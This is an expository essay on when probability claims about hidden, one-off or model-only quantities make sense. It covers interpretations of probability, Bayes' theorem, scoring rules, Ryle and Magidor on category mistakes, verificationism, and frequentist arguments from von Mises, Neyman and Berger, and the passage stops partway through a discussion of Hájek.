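# Probability Claims About Unobserved and Modelled Quantities: When They Have Meaning and When They Are Category Mistakes

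## What a probability claim says, and which quantities are in dispute

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is, with 0 for what cannot happen and 1 for what is certain. The mathematics grew out of letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in the 1650s about games of chance. People now also apply it to tomorrow's rain, a prisoner's risk of reoffending, the mass of a particle, and the truth of a scientific theory. Statisticians and philosophers agree on nearly all of the mathematics but disagree about which of these things can have a probability. Some hold that many such probability claims are category mistakes, meaning that they assign a property to something it cannot apply to, such as a weight to Tuesday.

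When someone tosses a coin and covers it before anyone looks, people can disagree about the probability that it shows heads. One answer is one half, since nobody has learned anything since the toss. Another is that the coin already shows one face, so the probability is now 0 or 1 and nobody present knows which. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter expects most people to hesitate and then grudgingly still say "50–50". In his terms, the uncertainty has changed from aleatory (about a future nobody can know) to epistemic (about something one could know but doesn't), and people use the same numbers for both.

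Much statistics teaching rests on the 0-or-1 answer, though it can sound pedantic. In 1937 Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval, a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value in, for example, 95% of repeated uses. Neyman held that any particular range, once computed, either contains the true value or does not, and that no probability in between applies to it. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that the intermediate number and the 0-or-1 answer belong to the same model and differ only in how much information is taken as given. For the coin, the probability of heads is 1/2 if only the toss is taken as given, and 1 or 0 if the actual face is too. Averaging the 1 and the 0 over the two faces gives 1/2 again. If Lee is right, the two people at the covered coin have answered different questions, and they disagree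 about which question deserves the word "probability".

### The rules every probability obeys

Andrey Kolmogorov gave the rules their standard form in 1933. They apply to a probability function, which is an assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 to a defined set of events. No event gets a negative number. The whole set of possibilities gets 1. And if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. (For infinitely many events most mathematicians extend the adding-up rule to infinite sums, which some philosophers dispute.)

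A probability function requires a defined set of events, so somebody has to fix the list of possibilities and the probability of each. For one throw of a die, the possibilities are the six faces, and the events are all the groups one can make out of them. If each face has probability 1/6, "even" has probability 3/6 and "odd or less than 4" has 4/6, because four faces (1, 2, 3 and 5) fit that description. For two coin tosses, one could list the possibilities as no heads, one head and two heads, or as the four ordered outcomes. Sharing the probability equally gives "one head" 1/3 on the first list and 1/2 on the second. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, remarks that nothing in the counting approach itself favours either list.

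The rules are also easy to satisfy. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), notes that normalised mass obeys them. If a table's mass counts as 1, the masses of its parts add up just as probabilities do, though we don't call a leg's share of the mass a probability. Assigning 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one obeys the rules too. So the rules cannot determine which probabilities to assign to the covered coin. They allow one half for each face, and they also allow 1 for the face that is up and 0 for the other.

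### What the number might describe

Choosing between them requires an interpretation of probability, which is an account of what a probability number describes, whether in the world or in a mind. Five interpretations are common, and each gives "the probability of heads is one half" a different meaning.

- Equal possibilities: heads is one of two equally possible cases. This is the classical view of Pierre-Simon Laplace.
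- Frequency: heads comes up in half of a long run of such tosses. The group of similar cases whose frequency one uses is the reference class.
- Propensity: the coin and the way of tossing it have a physical tendency, of strength one half, to produce heads. A probability that is supposed to be a feature of the physical world, whatever anyone believes, also goes by the name of chance.
- Degree of belief: somebody is exactly as confident of heads as of tails, and would regard 50 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Such a number is a credence.
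- Logical support: the available evidence supports heads and tails equally, whether or not anyone's confidence matches it.

A frequentist holds that a probability is a relative frequency in a long run of repeatable trials. A Bayesian holds that it is a degree of belief or evidential support, revised by Bayes' theorem. An instrumentalist treats probabilities as tools for predicting and acting on what can be checked, not as descriptions of hidden facts.

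The choice between a frequentist and a Bayesian interpretation can change the number as well as its meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind*, on Read the Sequences, describes a coin that you know is biased, but not in which direction or by how much. You toss it and cover it. Yudkowsky's frequentist refuses to give heads a probability of 0.5, because 0.5 is the one long-run frequency this coin can't have. The Bayesian says 0.5, having no reason to favor either side.

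### Bayes' theorem

The probability of one thing given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the other. The chance that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is therefore 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Bayes' theorem, from an essay by the British clergyman Thomas Bayes that appeared after his death, turns such a probability around. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

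P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and three tosses all come up heads. A two-headed coin gives three heads with probability 1, and a fair one with probability 1/8. The overall probability of three heads is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 1/2 divided by 9/16, or 8/9. Updating after each toss gives the same result, because each head doubles the odds on "two-headed", from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. A tail on any toss would reduce the odds to zero.

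Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but a frequentist may dispute the even odds at the start. If someone drew the coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads, the frequentist will accept them. If "even odds" only means that nobody has any idea, the frequentist will say that the prior is not a probability of anything. The choice of prior matters, because three heads would have raised a prior of one in a thousand to just 0.8%. In the Scientific American essay, Spiegelhalter says he sometimes uses a two-headed coin on his audiences to show them that their opening "50–50" depended on trusting him.

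The formula is the same whether the hypothesis concerns the past or the future. Lee illustrates this with a cat named Sophie, whose treats are 75% seafood and 25% chicken. She naps after 82% of the seafood treats and 74% of the chicken ones, so before she eats an unidentified treat, the probability of a nap is 80%. If her owner comes back to find her asleep, the probability that the treat was seafood is 77%, even though the flavour was fixed before she ate it. Lee argues that anyone who accepts the 80% has accepted the model that yields the 77%, and it is hard to see a mathematical reason to accept only the first. Frequentists and Bayesians still disagree about whether there is a philosophical reason.

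### Checking a probability against what happens

Whatever a probability is, people want to know whether it is any good. We can check a forecast temperature against a thermometer, but Spiegelhalter notes that there is no "probability-ometer" for checking a single forecast probability of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't. We can, however, assess many forecasts together.

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she states match the frequencies with which the events occur. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% probability of rain, and her 10% days and 80% days should match in the same way. This test is weaker than it sounds, as Dawid shows with the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster there who announces 50% every evening is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone predict which days will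 be wet. A forecaster who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right is also perfectly calibrated.

A scoring rule, which is a formula for grading forecasts against outcomes, distinguishes the two forecasters. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.25 every day and the crystal ball scores 0. A third forecaster, who says 80% before each wet day and 20% before each dry one, scores 0.04. This is much better than the 50% forecaster's score, even though she is badly calibrated (it rains on every one of her 80% days).

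The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by announcing the probability they actually hold. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from announcing 0.7 and 0.30 from announcing 1, where lower scores are better.

For the covered coin, a forecast of one half has a Brier score of 0.25 whichever face is up, while a forecast of 0 or 1 averages 0.5 over many coins. In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) uses this to argue against Neyman, who advised statisticians to state that the interval contains the true value. Read as a forecast, that statement is a probability of 1. For a 95% interval, it has an expected Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95. The difference is small, but the forecast that matches the interval's coverage always has the better expected score. Under a logarithmic score,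 another strictly proper rule, a forecast of 1 receives an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong. Lee grants that Neyman may never have meant the statement as a forecast. A frequentist could add that 0.0475 is itself an average over repeated uses of the method, so the argument still depends on long-run averages. It does show that someone who must give a probability and will be scored on it has a reason to choose one between 0 and 1.

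### Five kinds of disputed quantity

Grading a probability claim requires an observed outcome, but nobody will ever observe many of the quantities people argue about. So it helps to sort them by what, if anything, could settle a claim about them.

How the covered coin landed is already settled but hidden, and so is whether a patient is ill. Suppose Lee takes a flu test that detects 75% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people, in a place where 10% of patients have the flu. If the result is positive, the probability that Lee has the flu is 81%. Lee already has it or doesn't, and a laboratory test could show which. Dawid quotes Barack Obama, who called the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound "a 55/45 situation" because "we could not say definitively that bin Laden was there". Whether bin Laden was there was also already settled, and the soldiers found out during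 the raid.

The outcome of a one-off future event, such as tomorrow's weather or the next election, is not settled yet but will be. Because each event happens only once, there are no repetitions from which to calculate a frequency. Navarro and Foxcroft explain in their statistics textbook that frequentists can get around this by reading "60% chance of rain" as a statement about all the days on which the forecaster says 60%, though they call that reading weird and counterintuitive.

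A parameter is a quantity in a model, such as a coin's bias, that people infer from data rather than observe. If a coin lands heads in 5 of 20 spins, the natural estimate of its bias is 1/4. A Bayesian who starts by treating all possible biases as equally likely ends up with a distribution centred near 0.27, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a probability. In the lecture slides *Statistical inference*, Goldstein (2023) asks whether the coin's probability of heads has a real-world meaning or is "simply a modelling construct". Uncertainty about a parameter can also differ from uncertainty about an outcome. John D. Cook (2013) compares an ordinary coin, whose next toss is uncertain but whose bias is almost certainly close to 1/2, with a warped one, for which both are uncertain.

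Cook's next step concerns whole models and theories. Perhaps no single bias describes the coin, because the person tossing it can influence how it falls. The doubt then concerns the model itself. Giving the model a 90% probability of being right requires a defined set of events, and that set must also contain "some other model is right", which may include models nobody has thought of. Spiegelhalter and Riesch, in *Don't know, can't know* (2011), separate uncertainty about events, parameters and models, which one can express inside a formal analysis, from inadequacies of the whole analysis, both acknowledged and unknown. Interpretations of probability also differ most sharply over theories. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence although its objective chance of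 being true is 1.

The last kind is a pair of quantities that can never be observed together. Scientific American describes a British trial of more than 6,000 COVID-19 patients in which those on ventilators who received the steroid dexamethasone had a daily risk of death 29% lower than those who received only standard care. If one of these patients received the drug and lived, her survival with it is on record. Her outcome without it never occurred, so no later test can reveal whether she would have died.

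That patient's pair is partially observed. Doctors see one half of it in her and the other half in somebody else, so the data limit what the whole pair could be but don't determine it. A share of smokers estimated from a sample is also partially observed, but one could in principle ask everyone else. A quantity that is only modelled is different. Dawid imagines a statistical model of the world's weather that contains a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020. Thermometers could record both temperatures, but the correlation is a number in the model, and with one reading from each city there was nothing further to measure. Dawid asks whether the correlation has any counterpart in the real world.

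A rough test is to ask whether there would still be something to look for without the model. A covered coin has a face up whether or not anyone models the toss. Without the weather model, there is no Greenwich–New York correlation for that noon, unless one imagines rerunning the planet's weather many times, which Dawid finds "closer to science fiction than to real science". The test is rough because many parameters fall between these cases. A coin's bias, for example, looks like a fact about the coin if it can be tossed ten thousand times, but more like a device for calculation if it can be tossed only once.

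Mixing up the two can keep experts arguing when their positions are compatible. Forensic scientists who match DNA samples need to know how genes are distributed within a subpopulation, and they have disagreed about whether to model the genes of different members as independent or correlated. Dawid showed that both positions fit inside one larger model, in which the genes are independent or correlated depending on what one takes as given. One side had given the correlation a nonzero value and the other had set it to zero, but neither had said what in the population that value was supposed to match.

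## What makes a claim a category mistake

A category mistake ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind can neither have nor lack in the ordinary way that a grey wall lacks blueness. "The number two is blue" is an example. The error in "2 + 2 = 5" can be corrected by replacing 5 with 4, but no other colour would be right for the number two. Denying the claim hardly helps, since "the number two isn't blue" suggests that the number has some other colour. Calling a probability claim a category mistake therefore means that changing the number would not correct it.

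### Ryle's visitor

Gilbert Ryle (1949) introduced the term "category mistake" in *Descartes' myth* with the example of a foreigner who is shown Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The foreigner assumes that the University is another item like those he has seen, but it is the way those items are organised. Ryle thought that Descartes made the same mistake by treating the mind as a second thing alongside the body.

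Of Ryle's examples, the Average Taxpayer comes closest to statistics. John Doe can be a friend, an enemy or a stranger to Richard Roe, but he can't be any of these to the Average Taxpayer. So long as he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will imagine "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere". People are similarly tempted to think of a number inside a model, such as Dawid's correlation between the noon temperatures in Greenwich and New York, as a hidden fact about the atmosphere. The average taxpayer's income is still a valid figure, but it is a mistake to think it describes an actual person.

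Ryle drew on Bertrand Russell, who had blocked a paradox about sets that are members of themselves by ruling that "is a member of itself" makes no sense. Ryle applied the idea to ordinary language, arguing that a sentence with normal words and correct grammar could be nonsense because its parts were of the wrong types to go together, and that a philosophical problem stated in such sentences would need no solution. Later philosophers distrusted this tempting way to dismiss a question. W. V. Quine called it "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

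### What exactly is wrong with the blue number

In 1957 Noam Chomsky held that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical but meaningless, but in 1965 he decided that such sentences were ungrammatical. On his later theory, nouns carry features such as "animate", and "admire" requires an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the problem is that the features would have to be very specific. For example, Hebrew has a verb used only for picking grapes, and using it for picking dates is a category mistake, so Hebrew grammar would need a "grape" feature that it needs for nothing else.

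Most linguists still seem to regard category mistakes as grammatical but meaningless. The philosopher Ofra Magidor argues in *Category Mistakes* (2013) that they are meaningful. One of her arguments is that whether a sentence has a meaning doesn't depend on what the speaker is thinking about. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is unremarkable if the speaker has a pen in mind and a category mistake if the speaker has the number two in mind. If the sentence is meaningful in the first case, it is meaningful in both.

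Another argument that category mistakes have meanings is that people understand new sentences by combining the meanings of the parts. A rule that produces meanings for "two is prime" and "the desk is green" will also produce one for "two is green", unless someone adds a clause to prevent it. Those who think category mistakes are meaningless can add such a clause, since nothing guarantees that every grammatical combination of words has a meaning. Whether anyone can write a clause that blocks all category mistakes and nothing else is an open question.

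Magidor also points out that category mistakes have adequate translations and can occur inside true reports. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" may be true, which is hard to explain if "her toothbrush is pregnant" is meaningless.

Magidor's argument from metaphor is more contested. A critic who calls a poem pregnant seems to rely on the literal meaning of the sentence. On Joseph Stern's theory of metaphor, however, only the word "pregnant" needs a literal meaning, not the whole sentence. Magidor replies with a more elaborate metaphor, in which a woman "dropkicked the idea noisily off the nearest cliff". The whole phrase after "she" has to be reinterpreted as a unit, so it needs a literal meaning, and adding "she" can hardly take that meaning away.

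The case that category mistakes are meaningful looks strong even without the argument from metaphor, so "meaningless" is a stronger charge than most critics of probability claims need or can support. Magidor told Richard Marshall, in the interview *category mistakes*, that a question made of clearly meaningful words can't be dismissed as meaningless, however abstract it seems. "The probability that this theory is true is 80%" consists of such words.

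A milder proposal is that "two is blue" means something but is neither true nor false. Magidor answers with an argument from Timothy Williamson that uses two principles: the claim that two is blue is true if and only if two is blue, and it is false if and only if two is not blue. If the claim is not true, then two is not blue. If it is also not false, then it is not the case that two is not blue, which is a contradiction. One can avoid the contradiction by denying that the principles hold for such sentences, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees no strong reason not to. The reviewer also finds it arbitrary to call the sentence false. Magidor answers in the interview that if God made you bet on its truth value, you would bet on "false".

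Magidor explains category mistakes as presupposition failures. A presupposition is a condition that is taken for granted in making a claim, and on the traditional view the claim is neither true nor false unless the condition holds. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and so does "George didn't stop smoking". The presupposition is no longer a problem if the speaker states it first, as in "If George used to smoke, he has stopped." Magidor proposes that "is blue" presupposes that its subject has a colour. This fits the evidence well, since "The number two isn't blue" is as odd as "The number two is blue", while "If numbers have colours, the number two is blue" is only a strange opinion. Unlike the traditional view, she thinks that a sentence whose presupposition fails can still be true or false, although it is out of place.

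The same tests work on probability claims. A frequentist who rejects a 95% probability for the value of a physical constant will also reject 50% or 5%. The objection disappears if the claim begins "Suppose there were many universes in which the constant took different values". The frequentist is therefore objecting to what the claim presupposes, not to the number.

How odd a claim sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, observes that "Space-time is curved" would have sounded like a typical category mistake before the theory of relativity, yet it was true. What sounds absurd depends on what people take for granted, so a statistician who feels that a probability claim makes no sense needs an argument to support that.

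### Why there is no agreed definition

A typical dictionary defines a category mistake as assigning to something a quality that can "only properly be assigned" to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", the definition includes "Two is odd", because only odd numbers are truly odd, but that sentence is just false. If "properly" means "grammatically", the definition wrongly includes "the boys eats". Philosophers could instead define category mistakes by what is wrong with them, but they disagree about what that is, and most of the candidate faults also occur in other sentences. Magidor doubts that anyone will find a fully satisfactory definition, but she notes that people agree surprisingly well about which sentences are examples.

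Malik (2021), in *Criteria for Identifying Category Mistakes*, sorts predicates into families, such as the colours, and counts a sentence as a sign of a category mistake if neither its predicate nor any other in the family could be true of the thing. "Whales are fish" is not a category mistake by this definition, since whales are mammals. Neither is "Circles are square", although it is impossible, because circles do have a shape. "The number two is blue" is one, because the number two has no colour. The definition depends on somebody deciding which predicates form a family and what is possible, and people who disagree about a hard case will probably disagree about those too.

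Malik's criterion clarifies one dispute about probability, if the family consists of all the numbers from 0 to 1. Teachers often express Neyman's view of a computed confidence interval by saying that the probability is 1 or 0. If that is right, some probability applies, so "95%" is false but not a category mistake. Someone who thinks that no probability applies to the interval, not even 0 or 1, is making the more radical claim that "95%" is a category mistake. The two positions sound alike but need different arguments.

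### The rule that unverifiable sentences are meaningless

Much talk of "meaningless probabilities" comes less from Ryle than from the logical positivists, a movement that grew out of the Vienna Circle in the 1920s. Their verification criterion held that a sentence is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or can be verified by observation. They wanted to get rid of metaphysics while keeping science, but the criterion separated the two poorly.

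Taken strictly, the verification criterion excludes scientific laws. "All copper expands when heated" covers every piece of copper there will ever be, and no finite number of observations can verify that. The criterion can also count a sentence as meaningful and its denial as meaningless. Finding one white raven would verify "Some raven is white", but nothing could verify "No raven is white". If the criterion instead requires that observation could refute a sentence, only the second is meaningful. Observation can neither verify nor refute claims about long-run frequencies, since any finite run of heads and tails is compatible with any frequency in an infinite one. A strict criterion of either kind would therefore exclude the frequentist's own probabilities as well as everyone else's.

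In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed a looser version of the criterion. A sentence would qualify if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises didn't imply alone. But any sentence can meet this condition. For example, "Time is unhappy" and the premise "If time is unhappy, this apple is red" together imply that the apple is red, which the premise alone doesn't. Ayer accepted the objection and revised the criterion, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the revision failed in much the same way.

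Quine objected that single sentences rarely have observable consequences of their own. A claim about a coin's bias leads to predictions only when combined with assumptions, such as that one toss doesn't affect the next. It was also unclear how to verify the verification criterion itself. Some positivists replied that it was a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", which others are free to reject.

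Narrower demands for verifiability survive these objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle pointed out that we can often settle whether somebody is vain, which counts against any theory that would make vanity unknowable. Making this point requires much less than calling every unverifiable concept meaningless. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted probabilities only for events that somebody could verify, and he can defend that demand as a rule about probability without any general theory of meaning.

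### Five faults that look alike

Critics use "meaningless" for at least five different faults. Each of these sentences has one of them.

- No defined event: "There is a 70% probability that the country will be in decline by 2050." Until someone says what counts as decline, the 70% has nothing to attach to. It is like saying "That is green" while pointing at nothing, which even Magidor accepts is neither true nor false. The remedy is a definition.
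- A failed presupposition of the chosen interpretation: "In 95% of repeated trials, the mass of the electron lies between these two values." If the mass is the same in every trial, there is no such variation to count. The remedy, if there is one, is a different interpretation, such as degree of belief.
- Evidence that doesn't fix a value: "The probability that this drug saves a patient's life is 30%." Suppose that 80% of patients survive with the drug and 60% without it. The drug may save 20% and harm nobody, or save 40% and kill 20%. Both stories fit a perfect trial of any size, so the honest answer is a range.
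- An unsupported number: "The probability that this bridge will fail within a year is 1.3%", from somebody who has neither inspected the bridge nor looked at records of similar ones. The remedy is to do so.
- A wrong number: "The probability of a double six with two fair dice is 1 in 12." It is 1 in 36, on any interpretation.

In the sense used here, a claim is a category mistake only if one of its presuppositions fails. It matters which fault a critic has found because each needs a different response. If the bridge figure were a category mistake, inspecting the bridge would be pointless. A claim can also have several faults at once. When the statistician Philip Stark calls the probabilities in earthquake forecasts meaningless, one has to ask which of the five faults he has shown.

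### Testing a probability claim

We can tell whether a presupposition fails by naming the interpretation, stating what it presupposes, and checking whether the quantity meets that requirement. Below are the requirements of four interpretations, and whether the covered coin from the start of this report meets them once it has landed.

| Interpretation | What it presupposes | The covered coin |
|---|---|---|
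| Frequency | Repeatable trials whose outcomes can vary, and a reference class in which to count them | Tosses of the coin meet this; the one face now under the hand does not |
| Chance | A physical process that could still go either way | Not met, since the coin has landed |
| Credence | Somebody unsure of a claim that is either true or false | Met until that person looks |
| Instrumentalist | An outcome that somebody could check | Met, since anyone can lift the hand |

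Whether "the probability of heads is one half" is a category mistake depends on what the speaker means by it. If a critic says the claim makes no sense but doesn't name an interpretation, the objection can't be assessed.

A failed presupposition is not enough to make a claim a category mistake. "The king of France is bald" falsely presupposes that France has a king, but it is not a category mistake, because countries can have kings and kings can be bald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*, Libert (2016) considers this difficulty a reason to reject the presuppositional account. Likewise, "The coin in Anna's pocket has a probability of one half of landing heads" is not a category mistake when her pocket is empty. Its presupposition fails only because Anna happens not to have a coin there.

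When a claim's presupposition fails, it also matters whether anything of the same kind as the claim's subject could have met it. A coin melted down after one toss never has a long run, but coins can be tossed repeatedly, so talk of its long-run frequency is at worst a failed presupposition, like talk of the present king of France. If a constant of nature is by its nature the same in every trial, talk of a frequency that requires it to vary is much more like talk of the colour of the number two. Whether such talk is a category mistake depends on what kind of thing one takes the constant to be, and people have been wrong about kinds before, as they were about space-time.

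## The frequency view: why a fixed or unrepeatable quantity has no probability

The mathematician Richard von Mises wanted probability to be a physical science, in which people measure a probability much as they measure a mass. They would do this by counting how often an outcome occurs in a long series of trials. On that view, a constant of nature or a single election has no probability, because there is no series of trials in which to count outcomes.

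### Collectives and single cases

Von Mises called a suitable series a collective. It is a long series of observations of the same kind, such as throws of one die, in which the share of observations with a given feature settles towards a fixed value as the series grows. The share must also settle towards the same value in any part of the series that someone picks out without using the outcomes being picked. Dawid's example of a place where it rains every other day does not meet the second condition. The share of wet days settles at one half, but if someone picks out every second day, either all of those days are wet or none are. Because the days are not a collective, the one half is not a probability.

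In the frequency view, the probability of a feature is the value its share approaches if the series goes on indefinitely. It belongs to the collective, not to any member. Crovelli, in *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases*, quotes von Mises's example of insured men aged forty-one who live in the same country and avoid dangerous jobs. The group has a probability of death, but we can say nothing about any one man's, however much we know about his health. The phrase "probability of death" applied to him "has no meaning for us at all". Von Mises also denied that unique events have probabilities. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, quotes with approval his remark that probability theory has nothing to do with whether Germany will fight Liberia again.

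His brother, the economist Ludwig von Mises, made a similar distinction in *Human Action* (1949) between class probability and case probability. Class probability applies when we know how a whole class of events behaves but know nothing about one member except that it belongs to the class, as with a lottery ticket. Case probability applies when we know some of the factors that will decide a particular event but not the others, as with an election. He wrote that case probability is "not open to any kind of numerical evaluation", and he regarded giving a candidate nine chances in ten as a metaphor taken from the lottery.

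The brothers disagreed about why the world is uncertain. Richard thought some of its randomness has no cause, while Ludwig thought everything has a cause and we are merely ignorant of many causes. Crovelli agrees with Ludwig about causes but argues against both brothers that, if probability measures ignorance, it can apply to a single event as well as to a class, because we can be ignorant about either. He points out that bookmakers stay in business while setting odds on fights between boxers who have never met, based on common opponents, injuries, age and weight.

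A frequentist can reasonably reply that bookmakers build a margin into their odds and make their money over thousands of fights. The fights in which a bookmaker gives one fighter a 60% chance form a series, like a forecaster's 30% days. The profits show that the numbers work over many fights, but they don't settle whether tonight's fight has a probability of its own.

### The argument and its premises

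Stripped down, the argument against probabilities for constants and unique events is short.

1. The probability of an outcome is the value that its frequency approaches in a long series of trials under the same conditions.
2. For a constant, or for an event that happens once, there is no series of trials in which the outcome sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't.
3. So constants and unique events have no probabilities, except perhaps 0 and 1.

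The "except perhaps" matters because premise 2 covers two different situations. Nobody can rerun an election, so there is no series at all. A physicist can produce a series by measuring a constant repeatedly, but the constant has the same value throughout, so the frequency with which it lies between two given numbers is 0 or 1. By Malik's criterion, "95%" would be a category mistake for the election but merely false for the constant.

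Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, argues that probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 don't apply to constants. One of his examples is the thousandth decimal of π, which he didn't know but which doesn't depend on any random experiment. Another is the average income of London's permanent residents in 1935. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 is 0 or 1, and the only way to find out which is to find out the income. Neyman granted that one can formally treat a constant as a variable with probabilities of 0 and 1, but he thought this useless, since "the income was between £100 and £300" is a simpler way to say the same thing. Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can apply to a digit drawn at random from the expansion of π, or to London's yearly income in a model in which it fluctuates from year to year.

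Neyman was also more tolerant than von Mises, for whom the frequency concept was the only basis for calculating probabilities. Neyman compared theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, which are equally legitimate although they contradict each other. He cited the theory of Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and Bayesian, which could use earlier economic knowledge to give the London question an answer such as 0.7. Neyman wrote that anyone who arrived at such a number had either made a mistake or was using a different theory from his.

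### What the 95% describes

Suppose a laboratory measures a fixed quantity 25 times. Long experience with the instrument has shown that its readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 10. The 25 readings average 52.

The standard deviation of an average is that of a single reading divided by the square root of the number of readings, so for an average of 25 readings it is 10/√25 = 2. In a bell curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 of the true value. Whenever an average does, the range from 3.92 below it to 3.92 above it contains the true value. A range calculated this way therefore contains the true value in 95% of uses, whatever the true value is. For an average of 52, the range is 48.1 to 55.9.

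The 95% is how often, over many repetitions, this method produces a range that contains the true value. If the true value is 50, the range from 48.1 to 55.9 contains it, but another 25 readings might average 54.5 and give 50.6 to 58.4, which misses it. The ends of the range vary between repetitions, while the true value stays fixed. Before the laboratory takes its readings, the ends are random variables, so it makes sense to ask for the probability that they will fall on either side of the true value. Afterwards, the claim is that a fixed number lies between 48.1 and 55.9, and nothing in that claim can vary. It is true in every repetition if the true value is 50 and in none if the true value is 47.

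The 95% is also the long-run share of correct statements for someone who follows Neyman's advice and always states that the range contains the true value. The statements can concern different quantities. A statistician who uses 95% intervals on a thousand unrelated problems should be right in about 950 of them. In 1977 Neyman contrasted this "inductive behavior", a policy for adjusting actions to observations, with the "inductive reasoning" of his rival R. A. Fisher. Following the policy doesn't require being 95% sure of any particular statement.

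Bayes' theorem could give a probability for the true value, but only from a prior. Neyman objected that the unknown quantities in science are rarely random variables, and that even when they are, we usually don't know their distribution. If we fill that gap by treating all values as equally likely beforehand, the theorem gives a probability of exactly 95% in the laboratory's case that the true value lies between 48.1 and 55.9, which helps explain why so many people read the interval that way. Neyman complained that no frequency corresponds to this second 95%. Among all the repetitions that give the same readings as here, the true value lies in the range either every time or never.

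### A 75% interval that is certainly right

A procedure's overall success rate can be a poor guide to how far to trust it on the data in hand, because those data may show whether it is more or less reliable than usual this time. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, gives an example from a monograph by Berger and Wolpert (1988). An instrument always errs by exactly one unit, too high or too low with equal chance. Someone takes two independent readings and estimates the true value as their midpoint if they differ, or as the shared reading minus one if they agree.

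Suppose the true value is 8. The four possible pairs, all equally likely, are 7 and 9, 9 and 7, 9 and 9, and 7 and 7. The rule gives 8 for the first three and 6 for the last, so it is right 75% of the time, and the same holds for any other true value. But someone who gets 7 and 9 knows the true value is 8, because no other value could produce both readings. Someone who gets 9 and 9 knows only that it is 8 or 10, and the rule picks the right one in half of such cases. The 75% is correct as an overall success rate, but it is the wrong figure to give someone who has seen the readings, and Berger calls it "a silly report once the data is at hand".

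Berger doesn't regard this as a refutation of frequentism. A frequentist can sort the pairs into those that differ and those that agree, count the successes in each group separately, and report 100% or 50%. Both figures are perfectly good frequencies. The question is how far to take the sorting. If the frequentist also separates the pair 9 and 9 from all other agreeing pairs, then the true value, being fixed, is either 8 every time or 10 every time, and the frequency is back to 0 or 1. So the useful answer lies somewhere between "all pairs" and "exactly these readings", and the definition of probability as a frequency doesn't determine where. (Choosing a reference class for one patient raises the same difficulty.)

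Frequentists have questioned examples of this sort. Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, asks whether one from Berger and Wolpert's monograph exposes a fallacy or is "rigged". The effect with two readings depends on an error of exactly one unit, which no real instrument has. It doesn't occur with the laboratory's 25 readings. Their scatter doesn't indicate whether their average is too high or too low, so sorting by scatter leaves the success rate at 95% in every group. The example shows that an overall success rate can mislead, but not that it usually does.

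Another of Berger's examples is harder to attribute to artificial assumptions. Two scientists watch the same experiment, which ends with 9 successes and 3 failures, and both calculate how often a result at least as good would occur if success and failure were equally likely. One had planned to stop after 12 trials and gets about 0.07. The other had planned to stop at the third failure and gets about 0.03. Only the second result is statistically significant at the customary threshold of 0.05. Berger thinks it absurd that intentions should matter when the data are the same. But if a probability is a frequency in a series, it depends on which series is meant, and the two plans generate different series, so a consistent frequentist has to accept both numbers.

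### Can an infinite series define anything?

All of this assumes that the long-run frequency exists, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it often doesn't. Steeger, in a 2022 reply, describes the choice Hájek gives frequentists. They can identify probabilities with frequencies in trials that are actually carried out. But then heads can't have a probability of one half for a coin tossed only three times, because the only possible shares of heads are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Or, like von Mises, they can identify probabilities with the frequencies that would emerge if the trials went on for ever.

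Hájek argues against this second option in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*. His most damaging argument, which I think is decisive against von Mises's definition, is that there is no fact about how an infinite series of tosses would turn out.

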